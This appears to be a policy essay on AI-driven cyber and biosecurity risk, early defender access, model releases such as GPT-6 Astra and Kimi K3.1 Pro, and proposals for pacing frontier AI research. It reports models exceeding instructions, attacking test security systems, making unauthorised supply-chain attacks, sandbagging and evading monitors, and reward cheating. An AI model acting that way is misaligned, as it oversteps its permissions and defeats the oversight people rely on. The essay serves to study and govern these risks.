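Halving the lag cuts the useful time by two thirds. Organisations that update their equipment only twice a year could easily need five months to install a fix, so a four-month lag would leave them exposed even to flaws found on the first day.

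Giving the government access first also leaves other defenders less time. With a four-month lag and two months for fixing, a 30-day wait would leave trusted partners only one month to look for flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that earlier drafts of the executive order reportedly gave the government 90 days, which would have left them no time to look. Agencies can use the wait to protect their own systems, but the government could avoid most of the harm from the delay by letting the most important software makers start at the same time.

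A four-month lag counted from Glasswing's launch ended in early August 2026, and an eight-month lag ends in early December. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to use Mythos-level models widely by the end of the year. In June, Anthropic thought many other companies would have them within six to twelve months. If somebody stole the model's weights, there would be no lag.

Some attackers already have capable tools. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reported in November that suspected China-linked hackers had used AI agents to exploit a flaw in the program MONAI Label and take full control of a university server. No patched version was available yet.

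Faster AI research would make it harder to fix flaws in time. If hacking ability doubled every two and a half months, the best models' ability would grow by a factor of about 1.7 during two months of fixing, compared with 1.3 now. New models could then find more flaws before users had installed the fixes for the last batch.

### Fixing more software, faster

IFP's proposed Operation Patchlight would be a larger version of Glasswing and Daybreak. Over three years, it would give AI security tools and free computing power to defenders of critical infrastructure. It would also coordinate AI companies and maintainers to find and patch flaws in open-source code. Free computing would help, but judging by Anthropic's figures, the programme should probably spend at least as much on people to check reports and prepare patches.

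The government has already started to coordinate such work. In July it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws from government and industry and helps decide which to fix first. This could spare maintainers duplicate reports from different AI models. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything. At launch, the administration hadn't specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The uncertainty about data protection is more worrying, because a central list of unfixed flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive were highly sceptical of the government's promises, though one saw value in the project if officials run it well.

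Another approach is to protect systems before a patch is ready. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes Shirudo, a free Linux tool that uses AI to write small programs that block a particular attack while the system keeps running. If such a program takes only days to install, a defender with a four-month head start could spend nearly all of it looking for flaws. Somebody still has to know about a flaw before a program can block it, and Shirudo doesn't protect the many devices that don't run Linux.

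IFP also supports the Great Refactor, a project that would remove whole classes of security flaws at once. Much old software is written in languages such as C, which let a faulty program read or overwrite parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't touch. Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70% of their serious security flaws to such errors. AI would translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. The translation could introduce new mistakes, so people would have to test it thoroughly, and users would still have to install the result. The target date is 2030, so the project can't help defend against the current generation of models, but there would be far fewer flaws for later models to find.

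### Why biology needs a different approach

A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but medicine has no equivalent, even when the design work is very fast. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December, and most people had to wait until 2021 for a dose. The eleven months to authorisation alone are longer than an eight-month head start. Defenders would also have to guess which of many possible viruses to prepare for, whereas a software company can search the exact code its customers use.

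IFP expects AI to help attackers mainly by supplying information, including practical laboratory know-how. Experts still disagree about whether this would significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, and the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025. But models have improved on every biology benchmark since then, and some can design working viral genomes. Defences take so long to build that it makes sense to start on them before the question is settled.

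Restricting a model can still give defenders more time in biology, but much of the protection has to be in place before a dangerous model exists. Companies that make DNA to order are an obvious place to start, since an attacker may need to buy from one. IFP wants Congress to require these companies to screen their customers and the sequences those customers order. Screening works against many viruses and inconveniences few people outside biology. It would be much less effective if some suppliers didn't take part or if attackers made their own DNA.

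DNA screening is also a rare case in biology of something like patching. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins, and found that screening software often missed the new versions. They warned the software's makers before publishing, and several of them upgraded it. The upgraded software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. Early access can therefore help in biology when the defence is software.

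If a dangerous virus gets out, early detection gives everyone more time to respond. IFP proposes spending $80 million a year on a federal warning system that would add metagenomic sequencing to existing tests of travellers, patients and wastewater. This method reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a virus nobody has seen before. The system would cost about as much as IFP wants for CAISI's whole annual budget, which seems cheap given that it would also detect natural outbreaks.

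Detection is useful only if people can act on it. IFP also recommends stockpiling respirators, keeping factories ready to make vaccines and drugs, promising to buy antivirals that work against many viruses, and testing ways to clean indoor air, such as a form of ultraviolet light. Respirators and clean air are especially valuable because they work against any airborne virus, even before scientists identify it.

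### Defenders without early access

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 partners, at most a thousandth of that number.

Everyone who uses a partner's software benefits when the partner fixes it, which makes giving partners early access less unfair. Anthropic estimates that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so choosing them protects far more people than choosing small organisations at random would. But it does little for organisations that use specialised or home-made software, and nothing for those that never install updates. A small hospital may use both kinds of software and never update any of it.

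Smaller organisations can get some of the benefit through security companies. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that lets these companies build OpenAI's models into the products they sell. Their customers don't need direct access or much expertise, but they must be able to afford the product. The June executive order directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. IFP also wants AI companies to help secure the firms that manage computer systems for many small clients, because breaking into one such firm can give an attacker access to thousands of organisations.

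### Who chooses the defenders

Glasswing gave Anthropic a lot of influence over whose software became safer first. Amazon and Google, both founding partners, are also major investors in Anthropic. They would probably belong on any list of early-access partners because so much of the internet relies on them, but a company whose competitor gets early access may reasonably wonder why it was left out. Still, Anthropic has some reason to choose fairly, since it gives up sales while it restricts a model and needs the restriction to look worthwhile.

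Having the government choose who gets access removes the commercial conflict of interest but creates a political one, because officials could favour their allies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government. The change hasn't made the selection criteria any clearer. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that companies badly want to become "trusted partners" but don't know how to qualify.

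Whoever chooses which defenders get early access should publish the criteria. Reasonable criteria include how many people depend on the software, how quickly the organisation can fix flaws, and how well it can protect the model. Rejected applicants should get a reason and a way to appeal. Foreign defenders need particular attention because the June export controls cut them off completely, even though people in the US also rely on software that foreigners maintain.

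### When defensive tools can attack

The dispute over Fable 5 shows how hard it is to separate defence from attack. Asking a model to read code and fix its flaws is an ordinary defensive request, but an attacker can also use the answer to find the flaws. Filtering out such requests makes the model much less useful for defence, but allowing them will help some attackers.

Companies therefore try to judge the user as well as the request. Daybreak gives its most permissive models only to verified defenders, with closer monitoring. This is sensible, but each new partner brings more employees who might misuse the model and more accounts that somebody might steal. Expanding access to hundreds of thousands of defenders would make both misuse and account theft much more likely.

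Releasing a fix can also help attackers. They can often find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program, and then attack people who haven't updated. AI makes this comparison faster, so users may have much less than the usual 45 days to install a patch safely. Automatic updates would help more than keeping flaws secret for longer.

Finally, the model may exceed its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in the Hugging Face attack, a few weeks after OpenAI first gave it to government-approved customers. Specialised defensive models also refuse fewer requests than ordinary ones. Defenders who use them to test an attack should keep the agents off the open internet and away from systems they have no permission to access. OpenAI failed to do this in its own tests, so a local utility with a small technical staff would probably be safer leaving such work to a specialist firm.

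## Commercial release and its effect on risk

Early access for defenders is temporary. The company eventually has to decide whether to sell the model to everyone, and that decision affects the company's own research as well as its customers.

Selling a model uses chips that could otherwise run automated researchers. It lets outsiders look for faults and spreads abilities that only the company had. But criminals can buy access, rivals can train their own models on its answers, and the revenue pays for more research. Release is most likely to lower the overall risk when the company can still control the model and doesn't spend all the revenue on speeding up its research.

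### How companies divide their computing power

Outsiders have only rough and dated figures for the share of computing that serves customers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with around $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to running models for customers, which would put the customers' share at 29%. Payment records that the writer Ed Zitron published in November 2025 suggest that OpenAI spent about $3.8 billion on running models. If Epoch AI's research figure is right, the customers' share would be 43%.

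The split could easily be very different by now, and automated research makes it harder to measure. A model writing code for OpenAI's researchers uses chips in the same way as one writing code for a bank. Counting all model use as customer use therefore overestimates the customers' share, and the error grows as AI does more of the research. Stock market listings should help a little, because publicly traded US companies report the cost of providing their products separately from research spending.

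It is also unclear whether serving customers reduces research for long. Suppose a company moves a dollar of computing from research to customers. If each dollar spent on customers brings in m dollars, and the company spends all of that on more computing, with a share s going to customers as before, research later gets back

$$m(1-s)$$

dollars. OpenAI's sales in 2024 were about $3.7 billion. On Epoch AI's figures, m is 1.85 and s is 0.29, so research gets back $1.32 for every dollar it gave up. On the higher figure for running models, m is 0.97 and s is 0.43, and research gets back only 55 cents. Both results are too high, since OpenAI also has staff to pay.

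A popular product can fund research long before it makes a profit, because investors will pay for expected future sales. They gave OpenAI $6.6 billion in October 2024 alone. Serving customers probably slows a company's research for some months but speeds it up over several years. The delay is useful if safety work can catch up in the meantime.

### The gap between internal and public models

Releasing new models reduces the risk that power concentrates in the company that built them. Chan and colleagues suggest that spreading capabilities more widely could help preserve checks on power. Governments and businesses would also see what the models can do while there is still time to prepare.

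The release date of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra makes the gap between the company's internal and commercial versions look smaller than it was. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. It released the model less than four weeks later, on September 3, but most customers did not get those abilities. A company could measure the gap better by running the same tests on the version its staff use and the version it sells.

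Release also helps outsiders find faults. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But on September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests were different, so both results can be correct, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't rely only on its own tests.

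AISI sometimes tests models before release, so outside testing doesn't always depend on selling the model. Customers try the model on a much wider range of tasks. Their use reveals less about automated research, though, because they have a version with more safeguards and seldom ask it to train another model. A company could sell a model for months without learning how it behaves with access to the company's own code and chips.

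### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is rated "Critical" for hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer behind it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, received the same rating when it launched in November.

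Government testers later supported both ratings. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In earlier tests of this kind, AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find, but this time it did not. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

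| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools as they went, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

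The test conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had turned off the safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real defender might have noticed an intruder at some point in 15 hours. The test therefore doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, but it does show how important the safeguards are. Someone who got around them, or stole the model's weights, might be able to attack a fairly well-protected company for a few hundred dollars.

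OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with several protections. It trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests, added classifiers that check for misuse, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It also looks for misuse spread over several conversations. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch users could ask for defensive work, such as reviewing code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked the model from creating exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws. A small group of testers got the advanced hacking abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to approved defenders through its Daybreak programme.

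In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made twenty attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure should be lower, because the other layers may catch a request that the model accepts, and repeated attempts attract attention.

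OpenAI also watches for harm that no user asked for. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company monitors all customer use in which Astra works with tools, at "significant compute cost". The monitors check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task automatically. But Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded detection on sabotage tasks too. OpenAI has mostly seen this evasion when it instructs the model to hide, so it isn't evidence that Astra evades monitors by choice. Still, OpenAI is relying more on monitoring while its models get better at evading it.

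Releasing Astra to the public this way seems defensible. OpenAI can tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model, so it can correct many of its mistakes. Customers got a better model for most work within weeks, while access to the riskiest abilities stayed limited to a few people. But OpenAI alone judged that the safeguards were sufficient, and outsiders can't fully check that judgement.

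### Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published the model's weights in early November. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and Moonshot can't take the model back. Forkast, a news site, notes that people can copy the 1.4 terabytes of weights for Kimi K3, the previous model, and run them on computers with no outside connection, where nobody can monitor them.

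Moonshot tried to make the model itself worse at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's account. Moonshot noticed that its models got better at exploiting flaws with more training, although it had not tried to teach them to hack. Some of the ability came from security material in the general training data, and some from security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

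It then tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
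| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Much of what a model needs to attack software is ordinary programming knowledge, which Moonshot kept because customers want it.

We don't know how much the cuts reduced the model's performance in ordinary use, because the published comparison with and without them covers only hacking. The reduction can't have been severe. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Moonshot reports that the released model scored 65.7%, close to Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The uncut version might have scored higher still. The cuts probably also made the model less useful to defenders who write exploits to confirm that a flaw is real.

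Government tests suggest that the cuts left the model very capable of hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Neither completed AISI's hardest one. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks, needed no modification and cost about $42 per successful attack. Anyone could download a model with abilities similar to Mythos 5's about five months after the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5.

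Moonshot defends the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro by arguing that it didn't advance the frontier, since the model is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company also argues that open access helps people check old code that rarely gets a security review. AISI's results fit the first claim reasonably well, since Mythos 5 dates from June. But the closed models came with filters and monitoring, which their developers can still improve, so an equally capable open model isn't necessarily as safe to release.

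Moonshot's rule also allows it to release more dangerous models each time the best closed models get better at hacking, whether or not defenders have kept up. A better rule would be to compare a model's hacking ability with the state of the defences, for example by checking whether users have installed fixes for the flaws it can find.

DeepSeek's score partly supports Moonshot's decision to release Kimi, because withholding it would have protected few people if attackers could already download a better hacking model. However, Moonshot ran that comparison itself, and every open-weight developer could make the same argument about the others. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the scores with and without the cuts, because people could now reasonably ask other developers for theirs.

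### Copying through model outputs

A rival can learn from a closed model without having the model's weights. It can ask the model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The copy won't be perfect, but the rival can skip much of the research and the expense of finding good training examples. The rival may also copy the useful behaviour without the refusals.

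In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Forkast also mentions distillation allegations about Kimi K3. Outsiders can't tell how much any distillation contributed to the companies' progress. Chinese developers also have strong researchers, and the White House has separately accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

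Copying affects the risks of automated research by shortening the lead that a careful company might otherwise use for testing. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Distillation may be one cause, but better training methods and more chips could also explain the change.

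A company can make copying harder by hiding its model's full reasoning, checking who its customers are, and looking for accounts that send suspiciously systematic questions. These measures will annoy some honest customers, such as researchers who need to send thousands of similar questions. Companies could catch more copying if they shared information about suspicious accounts, since a customer banned by one company can go to another. IFP wants several US agencies, including the competition authorities, to help industry counter distillation. Their involvement could reassure companies that sharing such information won't break competition law.

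A model kept internal cannot be copied through distillation, so a company that fears distillation might release less. That would widen the gap between internal and public models. If a model could greatly accelerate research, the company might release a version without the most advanced research abilities and tell the government what the full version can do.

### What caution costs a company

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, users may be able to review the action and continue, but when a customer's own software calls the model directly, the task stops. A business whose overnight job keeps failing may well switch to a model with fewer checks, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is cheap to try.

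Delaying a release is expensive because each model is a company's best product for only a short time. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after about eleven weeks. If OpenAI could have released GPT-6 Astra four weeks earlier and still released its successor on the same date, the delay removed more than a quarter of the roughly fifteen weeks the model could have been its best product. The share of revenue lost was smaller, because customers could still buy GPT-5.6 Sol. But if a rival releases a better model during the delay, some of those customers will leave.

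Investors add to the pressure, especially at Anthropic, whose pitch to them depends on using AI to improve AI. The company's planned stock market listing would also let staff sell their shares more easily, so the people who decide on a delay could lose a lot of money if it lowers the share price. But a company that has just raised billions from the public can wait longer than one that needs next month's revenue.

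Company law gives directors some protection. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public mission. In Delaware, where many US companies are registered, shareholders can sue over that balance only if they own at least 2% of a private company, which is a stake worth billions if the company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Listing the company makes such lawsuits much easier to bring, because $2 million of shares is then enough. However, courts usually defer to directors who are well informed and have no personal conflict of interest. A shareholder could also sue on the grounds that the company had neglected its mission.

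AI companies may be most strongly tempted to keep their best models for research. An internal model needs no customer support or monitoring of millions of users, and rivals can't distil it. At present, companies need sales to pay for their chips and to show investors what they can do. But the more a model can accelerate research, the more it is worth to its developer relative to what customers will pay. A company with enough money could then decide to use its chips for research instead of serving its best model to customers. It could say it was withholding the model out of caution, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason.

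### Rules that don't penalise caution

IFP argues that policies on automated research should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. These aims conflict when a rule applies only at release. A company would then avoid compliance costs by keeping its model internal, where fewer people benefit from it and fewer can see the risks. The same basic tests should apply before wide internal use, as METR recommends, with extra safeguards against misuse when the company sells access.

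A common standard for safeguards would also help careful companies. OpenAI is working with other companies on a shared rating for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's rules. Regulators could use such a rating to require a minimum resistance to jailbreaks from every model above a certain hacking ability. Careful companies would then know how much protection is enough, and they would no longer lose customers to competitors that leave it out. Independent testers would have to assign the ratings, because companies can be lenient when rating their own safeguards.

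Reviews also need a fixed time limit. If every model with dangerous capabilities waited the same 30 days, for example, no company would fall behind its competitors by cooperating. Governments would need to pay for enough testers to finish on time. They could also let companies with a good record release minor updates without another full review, since a month is a long wait for a model that its developer may replace after eleven weeks.

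Publishing weights calls for a stricter process than selling access, because nobody can reverse it. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for less than two weeks before publishing the weights, and AISI's results came about a month after that. A two-month wait would probably have let outsiders test the model first. Most customers could have used it in the meantime, except those who wanted to run or alter it themselves. The testers would need permission to remove the safeguards, since attackers will do the same.

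A company should also have to tell the government if its staff have been using a much more capable model than its customers can for more than, say, three months. It could keep the model unreleased, but would have to explain why and describe how it was using the model, so officials could tell whether it was still fixing a safety problem or building up a private lead.

No single country can apply these rules to everyone. The UK and US can't stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China, and once the files are online, they can't stop people from downloading them. They could require large cloud companies to offer only models that have passed the tests, which would affect most businesses but few serious attackers. If foreign developers publish similar models a few months later anyway, domestic rules mainly delay access to these capabilities. The delay has some value if defenders use it, but foreign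 releases weaken the case for long delays that apply only to domestic companies.

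## Moving resources from automated research to safety, defence and deployment

A company can test its models, report its incidents and give defenders a head start without slowing its research. If the speed of that research becomes dangerous, the company can also spend less on research and move the chips and staff to other uses. No company wants to do this alone, and in July 2026 many of these companies' employees asked the US government to help.

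### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It argues that society may need more time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together.

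A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on July 28, the day the letter appeared, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. According to an early count that Mowshowitz relays in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, and half of the signatures came from Anthropic employees.

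The signatories' seniority is more striking than their number. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording.

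The letter leaves open which research to slow, by how much, when, and on whose orders. This vagueness made it easier to sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao thinks survival depends on it. Mowshowitz thinks much stronger wording would have lost important signatures. But in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says of slowing down that "no one knows what that means" in practice, and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first.

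### The Institute for Progress's proposal

IFP offers one of the more specific interpretations. It finds reasonable evidence that companies are quickly automating their research, though forecasts of when they will finish vary. A simple METR model predicts that more than 99% of research tasks will be automated in 2032, four years later than leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect. IFP considers the risks harder to measure but serious enough to prepare for.

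IFP proposes an if-then rule. Policymakers would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds based on careful analysis. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources out of the risky activity. IFP doesn't set any thresholds itself, but one might apply, for example, when a company's agents choose, run and evaluate experiments on their own successors without a person reviewing the results.

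The company could use the freed chips and staff to serve customers or build new applications like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It could also use them to make models safer or to strengthen defences, such as by patching software and detecting new viruses. Better defences would also let society tolerate faster research before needing to slow it down.

An if-then rule may also be easier to agree on than an immediate slowdown. Someone who doubts that automation will greatly accelerate AI can accept a threshold because they expect no company to reach it. IFP adds that under its proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The proposal aims to prevent daily jumps in ability as large as the one to Claude Mythos.

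IFP judges near-term policies by five criteria. They should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks of automated research never appear
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries
- avoid creating a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies

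Carrying out a plan might not meet the third criterion, though writing one easily does. If a company moved thousands of chips away from research because of a false alarm, it would lose progress it could never fully recover, even if its customers benefited.

IFP therefore wants CAISI to start with guidelines. It would consult AI companies in the US and abroad, chipmakers and independent evaluators. The guidelines would cover:

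- thresholds for unacceptable risk from AI systems that do automated research
- commitments to take a particular precaution, or make a particular release decision, at a given level of capability or risk
- how much human oversight automated research needs, and how much is needed for models that keep learning while in use
- preferred methods of alignment and security
- how to divide resources between improving capabilities and improving monitoring, control and alignment
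- which ways of improving capabilities carry less risk
- standards for monitoring and controlling agents

They should also explain how to move researchers and chips while keeping the companies commercially viable. IFP writes that it is "not arguing" that automated research currently justifies such a shift.

This caution is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decisions to CAISI. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a threshold based on speed alone could provoke months of argument. The company's staff might also be poorly suited to their new work, since someone excellent at training language models may know little about vaccines. Moving them to alignment or software security would use more of their expertise.

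### Why a limit on training compute could fail

The simplest alternative is to limit the computing power used to train each model. Large training runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. At the rate Chan and colleagues estimate, a developer under a fixed limit could still make its software about six times as efficient in a year.

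In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. The FRONTIER Act would cover only models above that threshold, so it would apparently miss most of the year's models from one of the leading companies.

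Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were relying too heavily on the scale of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were turning to models that reason for longer when they answer, and a limit on pretraining does little to restrict that.

OpenAI's chief scientist suggests limiting what comes out of pretraining instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes comparing models by their log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, it is

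$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A better model gives the right tokens higher probabilities, so its loss is lower. Developers would agree on a loss that none of them would go below until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as finding a successor to today's method of monitoring models' written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

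Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, which gives a limit on loss an advantage over a limit on computing. But recent figures suggest that such limits might provide little time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, tested on code that the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear as loss falls from about 0.70 to 0.68. Crossing that range would have taken OpenAI eleven months at the old pace, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

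A common limit would need a standard way of measuring loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models were equally good but one used 30% more tokens for the same text, its loss per token would be 0.54 when the other's was 0.70. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove most of this distortion.

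The more serious gap is that a limit on pretraining doesn't cover anything that happens afterward. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Anthropic warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely even more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, such as the rewarded cheating OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack.

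Companies could also save up algorithmic improvements during a limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) explain that a company that did this could jump ahead as soon as the limit ended, and that a rival might steal the unused algorithms before then. A company could also deliberately make its model's loss look worse. In the paper's example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be very capable. Inspectors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

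Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives safety researchers more time and a flawed standard can be improved. That seems right if companies treat loss as one limit among several, since a limit on loss alone might only change how they make progress.

Amodei's principles for legislation include a "speed limit" intended to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The limit could cover every kind of progress, including gains from algorithms, reinforcement learning and chips. But regulators would have to measure the speed of progress accurately and early enough to enforce the limit. In *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, White reported for the privacy association IAPP that Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, got a mixed reaction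 from policymakers.

Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways to "steer and constrain" an intelligence explosion before it begins, because progress during one would outpace normal policymaking. Developing several options seems wiser than relying on one, because companies could easily get around any of them.

### Limiting the chips used for research

Better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, but researchers need chips to find them, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Limiting the chips a company uses for all its capabilities research, including running its AI researchers and their experiments, should therefore work better than limiting the size of any one training run.

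Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose doing this in two stages. A company would first log every job on its chips, classify each one, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to check. It would then move computing out of capabilities research. They illustrate the change with an invented company:

| Use of computing | Before | After |
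|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The figures omit a small amount of customer use that feeds back into training. Customers would gain far more computing than safety researchers would, so this design fits IFP's wish to spread existing AI faster.

Anthropic has already taken a step towards such disclosures with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it allocates computing, how much research AI does and how well people oversee it. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these numbers, which it expects to change if companies agree to pace their work.

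The weak point is deciding which research counts as safety. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. That makes cheating harder, but it could discourage useful safety work, such as research on why models fail to follow instructions, which could make them both safer and more capable. A looser definition would let companies relabel much of their ordinary research as safety.

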